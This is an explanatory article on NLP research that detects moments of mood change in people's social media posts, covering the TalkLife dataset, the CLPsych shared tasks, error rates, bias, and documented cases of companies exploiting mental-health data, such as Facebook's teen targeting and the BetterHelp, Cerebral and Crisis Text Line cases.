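# Detecting mental-health change from a person's social media posts: the ethical risks and the safeguards

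## What does it mean to detect a moment of change in someone's posts?

Detecting moments of change is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers give a model one person's social media posts in chronological order, and the model marks the posts where the person's mood or mental state shifts. The task in its present form dates from 2022. It raises an ethical problem because the same output that could bring someone help on a bad night also reveals their distress to anyone who has access to it.

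An invented example shows what the marks look like. The writer is a woman called Maya, and her posts cover ten days.

| Post | When | Text | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, evening | Sam's cooking tonight. Good day, honestly. | none |
| 2 | Day 2, noon | New plants for the balcony, very pleased with myself :) | none |
| 3 | Day 3, late evening | Sam's moved out. Four years and he told me in a car park. | switch |
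| 4 | Day 4, evening | Work was busy, which helped. | none |
| 5 | Day 6, morning | Two hours' sleep again. | escalation |
| 6 | Day 7, evening | Cancelled on everyone. Easier for them. | escalation |
| 7 | Day 8, 2.40 a.m. | I don't see the point of any of this any more. | escalation (peak) |
| 8 | Day 10, evening | My sister's here. She made soup. | none |

A timeline is a series of posts like this one, written by one person between two dates and arranged in chronological order. A moment of change is a post or run of posts where the person's mood or mental state shifts. Post 3 is a switch, a sudden shift of mood from positive to negative, though a shift from negative to positive also counts. Posts 5 to 7 are an escalation, a gradual movement towards a more extreme mood, which peaks in post 7. Escalations can also be positive, such as a week of growing excitement before a wedding. Readers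 might disagree about whether post 8 is a second switch or just describes a quiet evening.

A label is a human reader's annotation on a post, marking it as part of a moment of change or as showing risk. Researchers use labels to train or test a model. A flag is the same kind of mark when a model produces it.

### The TalkLife corpus

Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues (2022) defined the task and created its first large dataset in *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text*. Earlier researchers had mostly sorted people or single posts into categories, so they could say who might be depressed but little about how that person was doing from week to week. The new definition was broad enough to include a life event, the onset of a symptom or a turning point in therapy, but the dataset covers only changes in mood.

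The posts came from TalkLife, a peer-support network where people post, react and comment as they do on other social networks, but mostly about their daily lives and well-being. TalkLife supplied all its posts from August 2011 to August 2020, 12.3 million in total from 1.1 million users. That was too many to label by hand, so the team needed a way to pick out promising stretches. They used changes in how often each person posted, because searching for phrases about self-harm would have skewed the data towards people who use those phrases. Change-point detection, a statistical method, estimates someone's usual daily rate of posting and identifies the dates on which that rate seems to have shifted. The researchers took everything the person had posted from seven days before each such date to seven days after, and kept the stretches that held between 10 and 150 posts.

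Methods based on posting activity rely on the assumption that someone who suddenly posts much more or much less may be going through a moment of change. Hills, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts* by comparing such methods with keyword searches and random dates on two social media datasets. The activity-based methods consistently picked timelines rich in moments of change, so the timing of a person's posts, even without the text, carries some information about when their mood is changing.

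The team drew 500 timelines at random from the candidates, each by a different person, with 18,702 posts in total. Three annotators from outside the research group, who had humanities degrees and were not clinicians, read every post. They could also see each post's time, the emotion the user had chosen for it, and the replies. They spent about five minutes on each timeline. They marked where a switch began or where an escalation peaked, and then the full run of posts that belonged to it.

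The researchers kept a label if at least two of the three annotators agreed on it. That left 885 posts in switches and 2,018 in escalations, together about 16% of the total. All three annotators agreed on only 8% of the posts that any of them had placed in a switch, and the one native English speaker marked almost twice as many switches as either of the others. The 16% also doesn't show how common such moments are in the population that someone might want to screen (the base rate), because the researchers chose timelines using a method meant to find ones with many changes.

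The models then had to label each post as part of a switch, part of an escalation, or neither. The model with the best overall score processed each timeline as a sequence. In general, models that did this had higher precision (the share of flags that are right) but slightly lower recall (the share of real cases that a model flags) than models that took each post alone. Both kinds of model depend on what people choose to disclose, so neither could have detected Maya's switch if she hadn't posted about the car park.

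### Two older lines of work

Tsakalidis and colleagues wrote that the potential risks of applying their work are "akin to" those of two older fields, personal event identification and the detection of suicidal ideation. They did not list the risks, but what each field infers about a person gives some idea of what they are.

Personal event identification means detecting from posts that something has happened in the author's life, such as a job loss, a separation or a bereavement. Li, Ritter and colleagues (2014) described an early system in *Major Life Event Extraction from Twitter based on Congratulations/Condolences Speech Acts*. They noticed that people respond to big news with stock phrases, so they searched for replies such as "congratulations" and "sorry to hear that" and found the tweets that had prompted them. These tweets covered 42 kinds of event, including weddings, new jobs, deaths,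 illnesses, lawsuits and break-ups. Given a new tweet, the system first identifies the kind of event, then determines whether it happened to the person tweeting, and finally extracts details such as the name of the spouse or the university. From Maya's third post it might return a break-up and the name Sam. Li and colleagues hoped that the method would help people keep up with their friends. They also proposed using it for targeted advertising, such as showing baby products to expectant mothers.

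Later work in this line focused on negative events. *Analyzing the Engagement of Social Relationships During Life Event Shocks* (2023) covers four: a romantic break-up, exposure to crime, the death of someone close and unexpected job loss. Its dataset includes only tweets about something that had recently happened to the person tweeting.

Suicidal ideation is thinking about ending one's own life, from passing thoughts to a plan. Detecting it means inferring a state of mind that the person posting may never have put into words. In *Discovering Shifts to Suicidal Ideation from Mental Health Content in Social Media*, De Choudhury, Kiciman and colleagues (2016) studied people who posted in mental-health forums on Reddit and tried to predict which of them would go on to post in a suicide-support forum. To find what set those people apart, they used propensity score matching, which compares people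 who are similar on other measured characteristics, so that the remaining differences are more likely to be related to the shift. According to the summary in *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data*, the people who made the shift used more self-focused language and interacted poorly with their community.

Like the moment-of-change task, the 2016 study concerns a transition. It goes further in one respect, because it makes a forecast about people who have so far talked only about their mental health in general. But its evidence for the transition is a move between forums, and a person might post in a suicide-support forum for another reason, such as worry about a friend. Tsakalidis and colleagues thought the set-up too specific because it gives a yes or no for one kind of change and does not model how a person's posts develop over time.

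### The shared tasks of 2022, 2025 and 2026

The task spread through the Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych), which runs shared tasks, competitions in which every team gets the same data and the same test.

*Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, 2022) describes the first shared task on moments of change, which moved from TalkLife to Reddit and used 6,205 posts by 186 users. As well as marking switches and escalations, teams also had to estimate each person's risk of suicide. Four experts in clinical psychology labelled this risk, and the organisers grouped the labels as low, moderate or severe. The organisers hoped that teams would use the mood changes to estimate the risk. The two teams with the best average results on risk did so to some extent. One concentrated on the posts inside moments of change, and the other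 trained a single model to predict both mood changes and risk.

*Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that asked teams for explanations instead of having them mark switches. It used MIND, a framework from psychotherapy research centred on self-states, which are combinations of feeling, behaviour, thought and desire that are active for a while and then give way to others. A self-state is adaptive if it helps a person meet basic needs and maladaptive if it gets in the way. Teams had to identify passages in a post that showed either kind, score the writer's well-being from 1 to 10, and summarise single posts and whole timelines. They worked with 40 short timelines from the 2022 Reddit data, which clinically trained annotators had relabelled. Jumps in the well-being score from one post to the next correlated only moderately (0.44)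 with the moments of change from 2022, so the two measures overlap only partly.

*Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) describes the return of switches and escalations within a richer scheme. The call for participation emphasised what leads up to a change. Teams broke each post down into the elements of its self-states and rated how strongly each state was present. They marked the moments of change and summarised the sequence of posts around each one. In the last and most ambitious part, they looked for patterns of improvement or deterioration that recur across different people. The definition of a switch had loosened by then. The language-model instructions in *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (2026) define it as a substantial and sudden change in well-being between two consecutive posts, with no requirement that the mood cross from positive to negative.

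The tools had also changed since 2022, when most teams trained models on the labelled posts. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, had the top entry for identifying the elements of self-states. They used general language models that anyone can download, and gave them a description of the framework and a few labelled examples. To detect the moments of change, they still trained small classifiers. One of the organisers' baselines for that part was zero-shot, meaning that a general model worked from instructions with no labelled examples. It did far worse than the best trained systems, though the model was small.

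### Who would use the flags

In 2022, Tsakalidis and colleagues had platform moderators and users of mental-health apps in mind. Moderators could use flags to order their queue, putting someone who is getting worse tonight ahead of someone who has been low but steady for a month. App users could follow their own mood over time. The shared tasks are aimed more at clinicians. A therapist who sees a patient once a week relies on the patient's memory for the other six days, and a summary of what changed and when could fill some of the gaps. Tseriotou and colleagues rule out using what the models extract for diagnosis and want clinical experts to review it. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues also present their system as support for professionals.

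The case for the research rests on these uses and is reasonable, because many people who need care cannot get it and much distress shows up online before any professional hears of it. However, the experiments tested models on archived posts, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone acts on a flag.

### Why a dated change is more sensitive than a fixed label

A fixed label such as "depressed" is already sensitive, because it can follow a person for years and an employer can hold it against them without knowing what happened on any particular day. A dated change also shows when the person is most vulnerable. A stranger who knows only that Maya is prone to depression knows something that may be true for half her life. From the marked timeline, the same stranger can learn that her mood collapsed on day 3, that she was at her lowest in the small hours of day 8, and that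 she had company by day 10. Someone who wanted to help her would get in touch on day 7 or 8, and so would someone who wanted to take advantage of her.

Tsakalidis and colleagues found that most peaks of escalations in the TalkLife data expressed very negative emotion and very often contained some indication of self-harm.

A flag marking a moment of change doesn't include the reason for it, but the surrounding posts often do, and researchers are now automating the search for that reason. Liakata, Hills and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs*, had annotators label 350 posts from the 2025 shared task for life events, in groups such as "relationship and loss" or "career and education", and for symptoms, including suicidal thoughts. They then had language models produce the same labels, and found that these helped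 predict the well-being score. Their study thus applies the two older lines of work to the same posts. Combining its output with a detected moment of change would give the date, direction and probable cause of the change.

What happened on Day 8 matters much less to a stranger a year later, whereas a diagnosis may matter just as much. But a long timeline contains many such days, and comparing them can show what tends to trigger changes in a person.

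### The safeguards in the 2022 ethics statement

Tsakalidis and colleagues describe their protections in an ethics statement at the end of the TalkLife paper. Before the study began, they obtained approval from the University of Warwick's ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. In the United States, this is called an institutional review board, or IRB. They also submitted a project proposal to TalkLife and obtained a licence to work with the data. This licence is a type of data use agreement, a contract that sets what the recipient may do with a dataset.

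TalkLife de-identified the posts before sharing them, which means it removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. The research team then did the same again to make sure that no user's name or handle remained. Anonymisation goes further and alters data so that nobody can reasonably link it back to a person. Making that link is called re-identification. The examples in the paper are paraphrased or invented. The annotators had contracts and fair pay, and were warned about disturbing content and advised to take breaks.

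The organisers of the 2022 shared task repeated the comparison with the two older fields in their ethical statement. They had every team sign a data use agreement and ran the competition in a data enclave, a closed computing environment where approved users can analyse data but cannot take it out.

Both statements also mention restricted release as a possible way to reduce the risks. This means withholding code, models or labels from the public, or giving them only to approved applicants. The statements suggest it could cover the code base and the annotation labels used for evaluation.

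## How often are the flags wrong, and for whom?

Researchers count a flag as wrong when it differs from the label that human readers gave the post. These readers often disagree, so a model's accuracy depends partly on whose labels the researchers use.

### How far human readers agree

The 8% agreement on switches that Tsakalidis and colleagues reported for the TalkLife timelines is the share of posts marked as a switch by at least one annotator that all three marked. If all three annotators mark Maya's post 3 as a switch and only one marks post 8, they agree on one of the two marked posts, or 50%. In the TalkLife timelines, agreement on escalations was 19%. Of the posts marked by at least one annotator, at least two marked 30% for switches and 50% for escalations.

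The team chose this measure because the usual statistics correct for chance agreement. Most posts aren't part of a moment of change, so even annotators who labelled at random in realistic proportions would agree on most posts. Correcting for this would have made the scores look poor, even though the annotators broadly agreed on the unmarked posts.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gaps, since the annotators had detailed guidelines, two training sessions and spot checks. The extra switches that the native English speaker marked were often very subtle changes of mood. The two-vote rule removed any change that only this annotator marked, so a model that caught one would be penalized.

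Agreement was no better among a different group of annotators, who labelled Reddit posts for the 2022 shared task. All four agreed on 13% of the posts that any of them had placed in a switch, and on 12% of those that any had placed in an escalation.

The four clinical psychology experts who rated suicide risk for the same competition also disagreed a good deal. Tsakalidis and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

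alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.43, whereas Shing and colleagues had reported 0.81 in 2018 using the same guidelines. The organisers of the shared task gave two reasons. First, only one person in the new dataset was rated "no risk", the easiest category to recognise even for non-experts, so the raters had few easy cases. Second, Shing's experts had a background in suicidality, while the 2022 group had broader expertise. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring levels, such as moderate and severe, but a service deciding whom to contact first might need to tell those levels apart.

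None of these readers met the people they rated. The clinicians read posts from a suicide-support forum, up to five at a time. Their labels record what a trained reader infers from the text, so a flag can match the label and still be wrong about the person.

### What the 2022 models got wrong

On the TalkLife data, the best overall model of 2022 had a precision of 0.397 and a recall of 0.264 for switches, meaning that about 40% of its switch flags were right and it found about a quarter of the posts that belonged to switches. It did better on escalations, with a precision of 0.568 and a recall of 0.461. A program that assigned labels at random in the right proportions did much worse, scoring 0.047 on both measures for switches and 0.108 on both for escalations.

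Another model in the same experiments relied on predicted emojis. It detected only 12% of switch posts, but 53% of its switch flags were correct. A different model detected 32% of switch posts, but only a quarter of its switch flags were correct.

Some of these errors are less serious than they look. If a model flags Maya's post 4 but the label is on post 3, the usual scoring counts one false flag and one miss, even though a moderator who opened her timeline would see the break-up immediately. Tsakalidis and colleagues also used measures that count a flag as correct if it falls within a few posts of the label, or give higher scores for more overlap between the predicted and actual stretches of change.

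The model also flagged switches mostly in posts that sounded happy, and missed the vast majority of switches in posts that didn't. TalkLife users often write about distress, so the model had learned to treat a negative tone as normal and a cheerful one as a change. In one paraphrased timeline, it flagged three messages in which the user wished everyone well, but missed the actual switch, when the same person wrote about wanting to avoid everybody and being in pain.

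The model found the peak of an escalation more often (a recall of 0.557) than the posts around it (0.408), and it found long escalations more often than short ones. The peaks it found tended to contain explicit phrases about dying or suicide. But it missed several posts about self-harm, including one from a user who planned to hurt themselves once their parents had gone out and another from a user begging for someone to text them. It also missed happy peaks, such as a post celebrating a year without self-harm.

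A model trained on one platform may fail on another. The organisers of the 2022 shared task tested a TalkLife-trained model on the Reddit test set, which contained 83 switch posts. Its precision for switches was 0.091 and its recall 0.012, which corresponds to one correct flag out of 11. The best team, which trained its system on Reddit posts, reached a precision of 0.490 and a recall of 0.305 for switches, and 0.697 and 0.630 for escalations.

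Predictions of suicide risk were not clearly better than rating everyone as severe. The system that was best at finding severe cases identified 13 of the 15 people clinicians had rated as severe, but 10 of its 23 "severe" ratings were wrong. The test set had only 32 rated people, so rating them all as severe would have found all 15, with 17 errors.

### The best scores in 2026

The 2026 shared task ranked teams by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either is low. *DreamerNLplus* (Zhyrko, Lal and colleagues, 2026) gives the full ranking for moments of change. The best team scored 0.600, and only three teams beat the organisers' strongest baseline, which scored 0.572. The winning score is the average of 0.639, calculated by pooling all posts, and 0.561, calculated by scoring each timeline and averaging the results (Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina, 2026, *psytechlab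 at CLPsych 2026*).

Switches remained harder to predict than escalations. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues reached 0.714 for escalations at the post level and found them consistently easier to predict. Buyanov and colleagues' system performed half as well on switches as on escalations, and they suspect that the definition of a switch is partly responsible. In 2026 a switch meant a difference of more than 2 points in well-being score between consecutive posts. Annotators derived that score from a clinical scale, so a model has to infer a number that the text doesn't state. Escalations are more directly visible in the words people use.

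The 2026 scores also don't show how much the technology has improved since 2022, because the definition and the averaging method have both changed. The 2022 average included the score for posts with no change, which is nearly always high, whereas the 2026 task scored switches and escalations as two separate yes-or-no questions.

The main reason for caution is that the test set contained posts by only 10 people, and the training set 30, so one unusual timeline could account for much of the 0.028 gap between the winner and the baseline. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not generalise. Several teams also protected the data by using only models they could run on their own machines, so these scores are little guide to what the strongest commercial models could do.

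A system with a respectable F1 can also raise many false alarms. Zhyrko and colleagues gave a small general-purpose language model five worked examples and asked it to mark the changes. It found 76% of switches and 92% of escalations, but about 70% of its switch flags and 61% of its escalation flags were wrong. Their alternative, a conventional trained classifier, was right more often when it flagged a switch (46% of the time), but it missed three-quarters of the switches.

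### Why most flags become false when changes are rare

These precision figures all depend on how common moments of change were in the test data. We can use the 2022 TalkLife results to work out how precision would change if those moments were rarer.

Switches made up 885 of the 18,702 posts, or 4.7%. With a recall of 0.264, the model found about 234 of them. Since these were 39.7% of its switch flags, it must have produced about 589 flags, of which 355 were false. The other 17,817 posts were not in switches, so the model wrongly flagged about 2% of them. In general,

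precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose the same model is applied to a platform where only 0.5% of posts belong to switches, a figure assumed for this example. If the recall and the false-flag rate stay the same, 100,000 posts give the following results.

| Per 100,000 posts | Switches are 4.7% of posts | Switches are 0.5% of posts |
|---|---|---|
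| Posts in switches | 4,730 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,250 | 132 |
| Missed | 3,480 | 368 |
| Falsely flagged | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 40% | 6% |

Precision is lower in the right-hand column because there are far more ordinary posts for the model to flag wrongly, even though it classifies any particular post just as accurately. To keep its precision at 40%, the model would have to reduce its false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.2%.

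A rate of 2% per post also adds up over a timeline. The average TalkLife timeline had about 35 posts in 15 days. If errors were independent, about half of people who posted that much without any switch would receive at least one false switch flag. Errors probably cluster in certain people, such as those who often send cheerful messages. The real share would then be smaller, but those people would each receive several false flags.

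The lower base rate is plausible because the team selected the TalkLife timelines to be rich in moments of change. The selection for the 2022 Reddit data was even stricter. Some timelines came from the weeks around a post in a suicide-support forum, and for most of the dataset the organisers kept only timelines that researchers judged "good" for the task. Switches made up nearly 7% of those posts.

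The false-flag rate might not stay at 2% either. A model that flags cheerfulness as a change would probably raise more false flags on a general platform, where cheerful posts are common. Retraining it on posts from that platform could help, but someone would first have to label enough ordinary timelines to include a useful number of rare changes.

### Whose posts the models misread

Most evidence about who is wrongly flagged comes from a related task, predicting who is depressed. For *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022), Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues recruited 1,006 Twitter users who filled in questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health and agreed to share their tweets. The researchers trained a model on word-use statistics from a year of tweets, and it explained 2.5% of the differences in depression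 scores among the 30% of participants they had held back for testing.

The model predicted depression only weakly, and it predicted social anxiety equally well. It did slightly better on generalised anxiety and on schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia. *Head versus heart*, a Facebook study, also found overlap between conditions, with 27 of the 31 word categories associated with loneliness also associated with depression. A flag of this kind might therefore correctly indicate a problem but point to the wrong kind of help.

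Many earlier studies had reported much higher accuracy, and Kelley and colleagues showed one way this can happen. A model classified 83.6% of people correctly when depression was defined by keywords in the tweets, but 57% when it was defined by the questionnaire. The keyword version is partly circular, because the model learns to recognise people who talk about depression, and they don't necessarily have it. Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues' (2023) review of the field, *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, found that only 16 of 119 datasets included independent information about users' mental health. In 57% of the datasets, the labels were based on neither such information nor clinical input.

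A model built from such labels is likely to miss people who are unwell but don't use the expected words, and race may affect who is missed. De Freitas (2024), in the letter *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, describes the central finding of a study by Rai and colleagues, who could predict depression from the Facebook posts of White participants but not from those of Black participants. Heavier use of the word "I" on social media, one of the markers involved, went with depression in White people but not in Black people, according to a summary of the evidence in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*.

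Rai and colleagues' main explanation was that depression may not show up in the language of Black people. De Freitas disputes this. He argues that social media is highly public, that many people consider mental illness taboo, and that Black people who also face discrimination have further reason to keep their distress for private settings. His letter has no new data to decide between the two explanations. Under either one, a detection system that relies on these markers in public posts will miss more Black users who are depressed.

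Detecting moments of change could in principle avoid some of this. It compares people with their own earlier posts, so average differences in how groups write matter less. But Tsakalidis and colleagues traced many of the 2022 TalkLife model's misses to its failure to account for the user's usual mood. They reported errors by type of change, not by users' race, age or sex, so their results can't show whether the problem was worse for some groups.

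This gap is typical. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024, two-thirds of which used posts from social media or online forums. Only 21.4% of the 201 gave any demographic information about the people in their data, and 5.5% reported race, ethnicity or cultural background. Five studies (2.5%) discussed whether the system worked equally well for different groups, and only some of those gave separate results for each group. Three-quarters of the studies worked with English text. Bleuze found no rigorous validation in realistic clinical settings and knew of no reviewed system in use in routine mental health care.

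Hardly anyone has checked whether these systems are biased by race or sex, so these figures don't show that most of them are. The racial difference on Facebook is a good reason to check. Until researchers do, a system's flags may be useless for one group even if its overall accuracy score is good.

### People who post little, or stop posting

A system that reads posts has no direct evidence about a person who stays silent. Maya posts nothing between the early hours of day 8 and the evening of day 10. She might be asleep, in hospital or on the phone to her sister, and a model would have the same input in each case, so the absence of a flag during that time doesn't show that she is safe.

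Published recall figures don't account for changes that people never wrote about, because annotators could label only what was posted. Tsakalidis and colleagues acknowledge that users may keep important parts of their lives to themselves, and say that nobody should use their results to draw conclusions about such cases. Because a timeline also needed at least 10 posts, someone who reacts to a crisis by going quiet would often have dropped out of the dataset before annotation.

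Even people who do post may not write enough for a model to predict their depression scores. When Kelley and colleagues divided their data into quarters by number of tweets, the model for the most active quarter explained 4.3% of the differences in depression. The models for the two least active quarters did worse than guessing the average score for everyone.

If De Freitas is right, some groups also stay silent about their distress more than others, because people who expect worse consequences for admitting it in public will do so less often. Better language models can't detect distress that people keep out of their posts, although other signals, such as a sudden drop in activity, might give a hint. But many people stop posting because they are busy or happy, so an alarm based on silence would also produce many false flags.

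### Can imperfect flags still help order a queue?

Supporters of this research can reply that a moderator who only uses flags to order a queue doesn't need most of them to be right. In the example with a base rate of 0.5%, the model flags about 2,110 of 100,000 posts, and 132 of those are in switches. A moderator who read the same number of posts at random would find about 11. Although 94% of the flags are false, a moderator who follows them finds about 12 times as many posts in switches for the same amount of reading.

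This is a good argument if the only harm from a false flag is the minute someone spends reading a post. It becomes weaker as the response becomes more drastic. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* points out that false positives may lead to unnecessary intervention. The flags also have to find the right kind of change. The 2022 model's correct switch flags were mostly on happy posts, so a queue ordered by them would have put many people who had just cheered up near the top. Escalation flags would have been a better choice, because most escalation peaks were very negative.

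When moderators have limited time, reviewing flagged posts first delays the rest, so someone whose distress the model misses may wait longer than if moderators had read posts in the order they arrived. If the misses are concentrated in one group, that group waits longest. A platform could reduce this risk by having moderators review a random sample of unflagged posts, which would also let it estimate how many cases the model misses.

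## Who could exploit a detected turning point, and has it happened?

A flag can be wrong most of the time and still be profitable to use. If a company shows an ad for sleeping aids to twenty flagged people and only one is having a terrible week, it has wasted nineteen cheap ads. Imperfect flags can help a moderator order a queue, and for the same reason they can help people with worse motives, who worry less about errors because other people usually bear the consequences. To exploit a flag, they need access to the posts, and they have to learn something from the date of a change that they couldn't already guess.

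Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, trained models on Reddit posts and warned of targeted advertising, workplace surveillance and malicious profiling. Companies have exploited information about people's distress, but in the best-documented cases they got it from sign-up forms and tracking software rather than by inferring it from posts.

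### Advertisers and the leaked Facebook document

Advertisers can already choose an audience by age, location and interests. A detected change would also let them choose when to reach someone. A dating app might want to reach Maya after her third post, and a gambling site might want to by day 7. Neither company would have to read her posts if the platform analyzed them and sold access to people in a certain mood.

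In May 2017, The Australian newspaper reported on a leaked 23-page document that seemed to offer something like this. Two executives at Facebook's Australian office wrote it, reportedly as part of a pitch to a major Australian bank, according to SFist (2017). According to Dixit, in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, Facebook could work out when people as young as 14 felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed" by analysing what they posted and whom they interacted with, and advertisers could then reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". The document also described a typical week, in which young people built up confidence from Monday to Thursday and broadcast their achievements at the weekend. The Center for Digital Democracy, a US campaign group, wrote to Facebook about the newspaper's report that the company was collecting data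 on young users' "mood shifts".

Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the premise of the article misleading and denied that the company offered tools to target people by emotional state. Facebook said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, using anonymous and aggregated data, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target ads. It admitted that the research had bypassed its normal review process. According to Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens*, Australia's online-safety office for children spoke with the company and then said it understood the data to be anonymous and aggregated. The office seems to have relied on Facebook's own account.

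If that account is right, the bank would have learned how young Australians tend to feel over a week. It could have used this to choose which days to advertise, without knowing anything about a particular fourteen-year-old. Picking out one teenager on a bad day takes individual data, and this is where the accounts conflict.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017, gave a very different account to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. According to the transcript from Tech Policy Press, she said the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or like a failure, and shared this with advertisers. She said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, that was a good time to try to sell her a beauty product. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) later wrote that the company, now called Meta, combined posts (including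 deleted ones), photos, comments and private conversations with information from data brokers about people's finances, health and browsing. She called the practice widespread throughout her time there.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that Meta dismissed her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed to its 2017 statement. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, has since made that statement harder to rely on by quoting internal messages about it in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. Joel Kaplan, then a Facebook vice president for public policy, had asked whether the company was really unable to rule out targeting people by their insecurity or mood. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." In another exchange, an employee said there was "some level" of behavioural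 targeting.

These messages suggest that senior staff doubted this kind of denial while the company was publicly making one. They don't identify an advertiser who bought access to unhappy teenagers, or a teenager who saw an ad for that reason. Facebook may have been targeting behaviour that happened to accompany low mood, which would also fit the employee's remark, though the difference would matter little to a girl who had just deleted a photo of herself.

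Later documents haven't settled the matter. *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24, on the emotional triggers that lead them to share branded content. To the senators, the presentation appears to contradict the 2017 denial. It shows commercial interest in young people's emotions, but studying 1,000 respondents is quite different from having a tool that picks out individuals. The senators also noted that Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the messages. Grassley was still asking for a full response in July 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), and Wynn-Williams had sued Meta the month before.

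Facebook acknowledged the 2017 analysis, but the targeting of individual teenagers by mood remains an allegation. Wynn-Williams saw the company from a senior position, but she is in a legal dispute with it and can't speak from experience about what it has done since 2017.

One of the internal chats mentions research into "young mothers and their emotional state". *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (De Choudhury, 2025) describes studies from 2013 and 2014 in which De Choudhury and her colleagues used new mothers' social media activity before the birth to predict changes in their behaviour, aiming to help detect postpartum depression. Nothing connects the two projects, but an advertiser of baby products and a postnatal clinic could both want this prediction about the same woman.

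### Therapy companies and a crisis line

Someone who signs up for therapy has often reached a turning point, and the company they sign up with knows when. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asked new customers about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and promised to keep their answers private. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, charged it with breaking that promise. According to the FTC, BetterHelp disclosed email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. It also told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could show BetterHelp ads to similar people. This brought in tens of thousands of paying users.

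According to Akerman, a US law firm, the agency alleged that BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of more than 7 million people in 2017 and 2018, and that Facebook matched over 4 million of them to accounts. Even without the questionnaire, an address on such a list shows that its owner had looked for counselling. The agency also alleged that BetterHelp did not limit what the recipients could do with the health information, including using it for their own research.

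The FTC finalised its order in July 2023, requiring BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp admitted no wrongdoing. It said it had used "limited, encrypted information", which it called industry-standard practice, and had never shared members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions with advertisers or social media platforms. This denial does not contradict the charges, which concerned the questionnaire and contact details. If the practice really was standard, other companies were using similar information in the same way.

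The second case involved even more detailed records. In April 2024, the FTC alleged that Cerebral, a telehealth company, had put tracking tools on its website and apps that sent nearly 3.2 million people's information, including names, prescriptions and medical histories, to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The complaint, as quoted by MediaPost, also lists treatment plans and "treatment appointment dates". A series of appointment dates is a rough timeline of someone's illness, and probably a more reliable one than a model could produce from their posts.

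Cerebral also sent more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards without envelopes, and the wording appeared to reveal their diagnosis to anyone who handled the post. For several months in 2021, former employees could still open patient records. The company agreed to pay more than $7 million, most of it in refunds to customers for whom it had made cancelling difficult. According to the complaint, Cerebral disclosed in March 2023 that its use of tracking tools amounted to a breach of protected health data.

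Crisis Text Line, a US charity that offers support by text message, shared de-identified conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that makes software for customer-service staff. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris used them to develop tools that help an agent judge a customer's mood and choose a reply. Loris had advertised its origins in "nearly 200 million messages". Politico drew wide attention to the arrangement in January 2022, and the charity ended it within days.

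The charity Crisis Text Line said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that the data had been secure and anonymised, that Loris had not accessed any since early 2020, and that it had asked Loris to delete what it held. Its chief executive added in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025) that the relationship was always public and that the charity made no money from it in the end. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objected that commercial research on such messages "crosses an ethical line" however carefully they are scrubbed. Crisis Text Line board member danah boyd said she had been wrong to agree to the arrangement with Loris.

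There is no sign that Loris tried to identify or contact anyone. The objection is that people wrote those messages to get through a crisis, and a company used them to build a product for handling complaints. This case matters to researchers who study moments of change because it began when a well-meaning organisation removed the names from sensitive text and gave a partner access to it.

### Data brokers and insurers

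Data brokers collect personal information from many sources and sell it, and their trade in mental-health data is documented. For a 2023 Duke University study, *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, Joanne Kim contacted 37 brokers as a prospective buyer. Eleven were willing to sell her what she asked for, which included information on people with depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. One offered aggregated figures for $275.

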